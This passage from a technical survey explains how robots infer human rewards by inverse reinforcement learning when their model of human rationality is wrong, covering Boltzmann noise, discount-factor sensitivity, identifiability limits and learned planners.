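The earlier example of people who carry a mug in either hand shows the difference. Suppose a person's true weight on protecting the laptop is 2.4 and the detour lowers their reward by 1, so with β at 1 they take the long route 80% of the time. They use their right hand on 90% of trips, however much they want to protect the laptop. Two models of this person each make one error. The first assumes the detour lowers their reward by 2, and the second predicts that people use each hand equally often. The robot considers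 weights on protecting the laptop from 0 to 4.

| Model | Divergence | Largest error the theorem allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about hands, wrong about the detour | 0.09 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Right about the detour, wrong about hands | 0.37 | 4.0 | 0 |

The second model has four times the divergence, and the ceiling on its error is too high to rule out any weight on the robot's list, but the robot still infers the right weight with it. The theorem is therefore compatible with Milli and Dragan's counterexample, in which the model that predicts behaviour better leads to worse inferences.

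The severe harm that Chan and colleagues found when a robot ignored a person's bias is also consistent with the bound. The bound allows larger errors as the divergence grows, and their robot assumed a very reliable person, with β at 10, which can make the divergence large. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options 10% of the time, and the options differ in reward by 1. The divergence is 0.09 if the robot assumes a β of 1, but 0.67 if it assumes a β of 10. Chan and colleagues also scored the robot by log loss, which can be large when the robot is confident in an answer that is only slightly wrong.

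### Departures that the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2022) asked exactly which kinds of behaviour a robot can misunderstand and still learn a good enough reward. They assumed unlimited data and considered two standards. Under the weaker standard, the learned reward must make the same behaviour optimal as the true reward does. Under the stricter one, it must also rank all other ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward does.

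| What the robot assumes | Departures tolerated under the weaker standard | Departures tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model, one action at a time | Any, provided the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | Only a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a different noise level |
| A perfectly rational person | None | None |

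The first row favours the Boltzmann model, because the robot can learn which option is best even if people's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. Suppose someone takes the best of three routes 50% of the time, the middle one 20%, and the worst 30% out of habit. The robot will correctly learn which route is best, but it will rank the worst route above the middle one, so it will choose badly if the best route is closed.

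The same result shows where the Boltzmann model fails. If a person has never noticed the short route, the best action is not the one they take most often, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the weights. Their result concerns what a robot would eventually learn from unlimited data of one kind. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped, but their robots learned from limited data, and some had to weigh one kind of feedback against another.

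### When a slight error about time or chance is enough

None of the three models in the table tolerates a wrong discount factor. The 2022 paper left open whether a slightly wrong one would do only slight harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. It used a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all behaviour identically, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they rank it in opposite orders.

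A variation on their example shows why. Someone can go straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Under one reward function, stopping at the café doesn't change the total reward. Under another, the person gains 90 points by entering the café and loses 100 by leaving it one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later loss at 90 points, which cancels the gain, so they behave the same way under both reward functions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stop results in a net loss of 9 points under the second.

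The robot sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it infers the same reward, which cannot be close to the true reward in both. If it assumed 0.901 instead of 0.99, the net loss would be only 0.1, but making the bonus and charge 100 times as large would raise it to 10.

Errors about chance work similarly. Suppose a person believes a shortcut is equally likely to be clear or crowded. They may value a clear shortcut at 10 and a crowded one at −8, or the reverse. Either way, the shortcut is worth 1 to them on average, so they behave the same. A robot that puts the chance of a clear shortcut at 60% would value the shortcut at 2.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second.

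Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. With β at 1, someone who values the long route 0.001 more than the short one takes it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.975% of the time, so the robot could easily confuse them. Either person would lose only 0.001 in reward from the mistake, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that such weak preferences are unlikely. Requiring rewards to be large does not remove the problem, because both routes could be worth about 1,000 and still differ by 0.001.

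These are worst-case results, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. They are compatible with the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues for two reasons. The first is that they use different measures of reward error. Under the squared distance, preferences of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost the same, while multiplying a reward function by 1,000 gives one that is far from the original, although both rank all behaviour identically. Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance on these grounds.

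The second reason is that strong log-concavity rules out cases like the café. Adding a bonus and a charge that cancel doesn't change the probability of any action, so the curve is flat in that direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues had only one unknown number in each experiment, so rewards could not cancel in this way.

Skalse and Abate similarly note that their negative results may not hold when the robot considers only a restricted set of reward functions, such as those that reward only one step. A short list of well-chosen features can therefore protect a robot from small errors in its human model, if the true reward is on the list. A very flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, provides less of this protection.

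### What the robot learns instead

The most recent theory of what a robot learns when its human model is wrong comes from Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a person whose behaviour fits the assumed model, but with slightly different weights from the true ones, and prove that the robot's loss in a new environment has two main parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the robot sees more demonstrations. The other is proportional to how far the person falls short of the best behaviour, and no number of demonstrations removes it, so the robot ends up roughly as good at the task as the person it watched.

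This covers someone who is noisier or steadier than the robot assumes. The extra loss then grows with the square of the relative error in β, so an error of 20% costs up to four times as much as one of 10%. (Skalse and Abate count a wrong β as harmless because they only check how the learned reward ranks behaviour. Villin and colleagues' robot also copies the person's level of randomness, so the scale of the weights matters.)

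The guarantee applies only if the same slightly different weights explain the person's behaviour in every environment where the robot can watch them. A person who overlooks a short route in one building but finds one in another would not meet this condition.

Villin and colleagues also treat the curvature of the likelihood as a measure of information, much like the constant c. Where the curvature is zero, the robot cannot learn a weight in that environment, however much data it has. Their robot therefore chooses the environment in which it watches the person, for instance by changing the friction or mass of an object. In experiments, it learned an equally useful reward from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

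A robot's model of a person can be wrong even when it fits their behaviour well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that some reward function fits any behaviour perfectly under the maximum-entropy model, as long as the person takes every action at least some of the time. One such reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. If someone takes the long route on 80% of trips because they seldom remember the short one, the robot can give the long route a reward of log 0.8, or −0.22, and the short route log 0.2, or −1.61. The model then predicts exactly how often they take each route, and the robot concludes that they prefer the long one.

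## Whether preferences and biases can be told apart from behaviour

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value for it. When a robot tries to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong, the person's behaviour may identify neither. For example, suppose a robot misjudges a person who seldom remembers the short route. Watching them for longer would not correct the robot if its model already predicts how often they take each route.

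### Doubling the rewards and halving β

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the Boltzmann model's predictions unchanged, so a robot using the model cannot tell whether a person cares a little and chooses carefully or cares more and chooses less carefully. If someone takes the long route round a laptop on 88% of trips, the reward for that route may be 1 higher than for the short one, with a β of 2, or 2 higher, with a β of 1.

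A robot that serves one person can usually ignore whether that person has a weak preference and chooses carefully or has a strong preference and chooses carelessly, because both descriptions rank the routes in the same order. The difference matters when the robot has to compare people. Suppose Anna takes the long route on 88% of trips, Ben takes the short route on 73%, and the robot must choose one route for both of them. If β, which measures how carefully a person chooses, is 1 for both, Anna's preference has a strength of 2 and Ben's a strength of 1, so the robot should take the long route. If Ben is more careless, with a β of 0.25, his preference has a strength of 4 and the robot should take the short route. To tell which is true, the robot needs outside information, such as Ben's behaviour in a task where it already knows his reward.

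Economists interpret the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in economic models the person never makes a mistake. Each option's reward has an extra part that the person knows and the observer does not, so choices look random only to the observer. On this interpretation, someone who takes the short route on 12% of trips may be running late for a meeting on those days. A robot standing in for them on those days should then take the short route, but if those trips were mistakes, it should take the long one. Records of the person's trips fit both interpretations equally well.

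Behaviour also doesn't provide enough information to determine the reward for every single step. In a building with 100 locations and five actions at each, there are 500 rewards to infer. The probabilities of the five actions at each location must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers. The café bonus and charge that cancelled each other out are an example of rewards that behaviour can't reveal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no amount of data from one environment can solve this problem, though rewards that depend only on location are sometimes recoverable up to a constant. Economists often solve it by fixing the reward of one action at each location, for instance by giving standing still a reward of 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the rewards are wrong and its predictions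 for a changed environment may be wrong too.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

A robot could in principle close the gap in step rewards by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments, but even that can fail when the person may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The robot sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

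For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour. The table lists five pairs of planner and reward function that fit someone who carries a mug the long way round a laptop every day.

| What the person wants | How they plan | What a robot should do for them |
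|---|---|---|
| To protect the laptop | Well | Keep the mug away from the laptop |
| To be quick | Well, but without knowing the short route | Take the short route |
| Nothing | By fixed routine | Anything |
| To do exactly what they do at each step | By taking the best immediate reward | Copy them |
| To have the mug pass close to the laptop | By always picking the worst option | Carry the mug past the laptop |

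The last three are implausible, but the robot cannot rule them out by watching the person. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing from further observation.

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose one of two routes is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot doesn't know which is which. If it picks one, it may lose 2 compared with the better route. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever route is better, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

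### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. A program for any pair that fits therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
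2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into an absurd pair, such as "want nothing, and do this".
3. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible length.

The reversed pair, in which the person always picks the worst option, is about as simple as the sensible pair. To get it, a programmer only has to change the sign of every reward and make the planner minimise the total instead of maximising it.

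This proof shows that absurd pairs are nearly the simplest, but not that the sensible pair is more complex than they are. Even small differences in complexity can matter. A common way of favouring simple theories halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program, so a theory that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that a sensible pair needs extra information because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants gave different answers about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

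The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character program "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This requirement is reasonable, but the reversed pair's program is still almost the same length as the sensible pair's. Which one is slightly shorter may depend on whether maxima or minima are easier to compute in the language. A robot that chose between the pairs on this basis would be relying on a feature of the language.

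Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the person who wants nothing, because their planner takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Penalising only complex rewards favours that person, and penalising only complex planners favours the one who wants to do exactly what they do. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude both, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other absurd pairs to meet that requirement.

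### Learning the planner from data

A robot therefore needs some assumption about planners, but it could be weaker than a specific list of biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of why assuming a specific bias is risky. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A robot that attributes this to temptation may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

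Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and tried two methods, each with one further assumption:

- **With known rewards.** The robot knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the others.
- **Without known rewards.** The robot assumes that the person is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

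They tested both methods on six simulated people in random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One person was perfectly rational, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other two were prone to temptation, and only one of them foresaw it. Each person also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The robot had 8,000 examples of each person's behaviour, and the first method used known rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the achievable reward that a robot would earn by planning with the rewards it inferred, averaged over the six people in each column.

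| Human model | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect rationality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-perfect rationality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions overall, but much of the gain came from adapting to noise. A designer who knew only whether people were noisy could have picked the better standard assumption each time and scored 87% and 85%. Learning the planner without known rewards improved on these scores by at most one percentage point, while learning it with known rewards added nearly 8 points for noisy people, almost all from the two who were prone to temptation.

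The last row shows what happened when Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation. The score for people without noise rose to 96%, although five of those six people were biased. They concluded that planning with an approximate network lowered the score more than learning biases raised it. However, the exact planner did very badly with several of the noisy people, so its advantage depended on people being consistent.

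The second method depended on the assumption that behaviour is nearly rational. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on a perfect planner, its average score fell to 3%. Without that training, the network could fit behaviour equally well as a search for low rewards or for high ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

That failed version also predicted the rational person's actions best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of them. The exact planner predicted only 26%, but recovered 98% of the achievable reward. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which makes the exact move hard to predict. Still, a designer who chose the model by its predictions would have chosen the one that learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

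### Tasks where the reward is known

Later work suggests that the loss in performance from using a network was a limitation of the earlier method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. On the same grids, it scored close to the maximum for all twelve simulated people, and at least as high as Shah and colleagues' first method for each.

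They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with training data from 1,280 tasks. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The robot scored 0.82, where 1 means the object is at the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot that knew the true reward. In a simpler reaching task, the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side from the goal. The robot still scored 0.93, because it had seen enough examples to learn where the goal was relative to the circle. With only 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the score fell to 0.50.

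Known rewards can therefore resolve even a complete reversal, if people later behave as they did in training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks, which makes this condition hard to meet. Training data from a laboratory game, for example, would not distinguish someone who plans well everywhere from someone who plans well in the game but badly at home.

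The method is most convincing with real people when the activity makes clear what the reward is. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. From this assumption and some restrictions on what the players might believe, the researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. Few of a household robot's tasks have such an obvious goal.

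### People who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, studies what a robot can infer from someone who improves with experience. The weaker of its two assumptions is that the person has vanishing regret, meaning the average reward they lose per choice by not making the best choice shrinks towards zero.

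A robot can infer very little about what people want from the assumption that they have no regret. Suppose an office worker takes coffee every day. They have no regret if they like only coffee, and none if they like coffee, tea and juice equally. The robot sees the same choices in both cases, so it must estimate the same rewards. In at least one case, that estimate will be wrong by at least half the distance between the two possible sets of rewards. Seeing the worker take coffee on more days does not reduce this minimum error.

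The robot can still learn what to serve. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a robot that copies the person's previous choice each time has a total loss at most 1 greater than the person's. But copying gives it no basis for choosing what to serve when the coffee runs out.

The stronger assumption is that the person chooses with Boltzmann noise and that their estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The robot can then estimate the rewards from how often the person chooses each drink. Suppose they choose coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and juice 10%. The robot takes the logarithm of each share, subtracts the average of the three logarithms, and divides by β. With a β of 1, this gives 0.83 for coffee, 0.14 for tea and −0.96 for juice. The paper proves that the average error of such estimates shrinks as observations accumulate, and extends the result to tasks with many states.

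The guarantee requires the robot to know β, since a β of 2 would halve all three values. It also requires the rewards to add up to a known total, because adding the same amount to every drink's reward doesn't change the person's choices. The limit on the error is loose when the person rarely chooses some option. Most importantly, the ranking of tea above juice comes from the assumption that people make small mistakes more often than large ones. If the worker drinks tea only because the urn is next to their desk, the robot will wrongly infer that they prefer it. The robot can learn from noise in a person's choices only when it knows what kind of noise it is. Similarly, if the robot knows that a person is optimistic, it can learn which of two prizes they value more when they take a risk that a rational person would avoid.

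### Acting when several rewards fit

A robot may be able to act sensibly without finding the true reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that it keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error.

In one example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The robot has to estimate how much more she would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The robot has one demonstration and five comparisons, and estimates from the rewards that fit them range from −0.62 to 1.02. It therefore answers 0.2, the midpoint, and can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily, as most methods do, it could have been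 wrong by as much as 1.64.

With this method, the robot can measure how much it doesn't know. Here the range includes zero, so the robot cannot tell which policy Alice prefers and should ask her before acting. Each new piece of evidence can only remove candidates, so combining different kinds of feedback narrows the range at least as much as using any one alone.

However, evidence can rule out candidate rewards only if the robot assumes something about how people behave. Lazzati and Metelli, for instance, assume that a demonstration falls short of the best possible one by no more than a known amount. If the robot allowed for every possible way of planning, it could never rule out any reward, and the range would extend equally far in both directions. Caution protects the robot against the uncertainty that remains after it has made assumptions about how people plan, but cannot replace those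 assumptions.

Another response is to set a weaker goal than recovering the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately preserves how the players respond to each other. Even this can be impossible if the learner sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Asking the person

Asking someone whether they want to protect the laptop is often the most useful thing a robot can do. But answers need interpreting just as actions do, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. Any set of answers could come from a person who always says the opposite of what they want. More realistically, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases.

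A robot might learn more by examining how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she stays in the game. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Her move is the same either way, but her reasoning is different. An observer could read a computer player's reasoning in its program, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest, but no one can yet read a person's reasoning from their brain in this way.

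People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, since observation alone cannot establish them. For example, one might assume that someone who regrets a choice every time they make it is probably making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would let a robot infer the rest from data.

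### The answer built into a simple model

The Boltzmann model avoids this problem by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that people value most the options they choose most often, and everything the robot infers about preferences depends on this assumption. Critics are right that the model assumes which actions are mistakes, but the assumption is a good one for many everyday choices, and it immediately rules out the absurd pairs.

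Richer models also rely on assumptions about which choices reflect biases rather than preferences. In a model of temptation, the doughnut counts as a lapse, and in a model of limited planning, the nearby cup of tea counts as an oversight. But a richer model can add a second plausible explanation, such as that the person didn't notice a short route, which keeps the robot from becoming falsely certain.

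That doubt is useful only if the robot considers just a few explanations. A robot that considered every possible planner would learn nothing, but if it restricts both the rewards and the planners, it can sometimes find that an explanation fails. For example, Banerjee and colleagues could detect that their simulated driver was overlooking ice because they allowed only a few adjustments to the reward, none of which reproduced the driving.

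The robot can also gather the evidence it lacks, for instance by pointing out the short route and seeing whether the person takes it. To learn anything from the response, it must still assume that people tend to take a better option when they hear of one.
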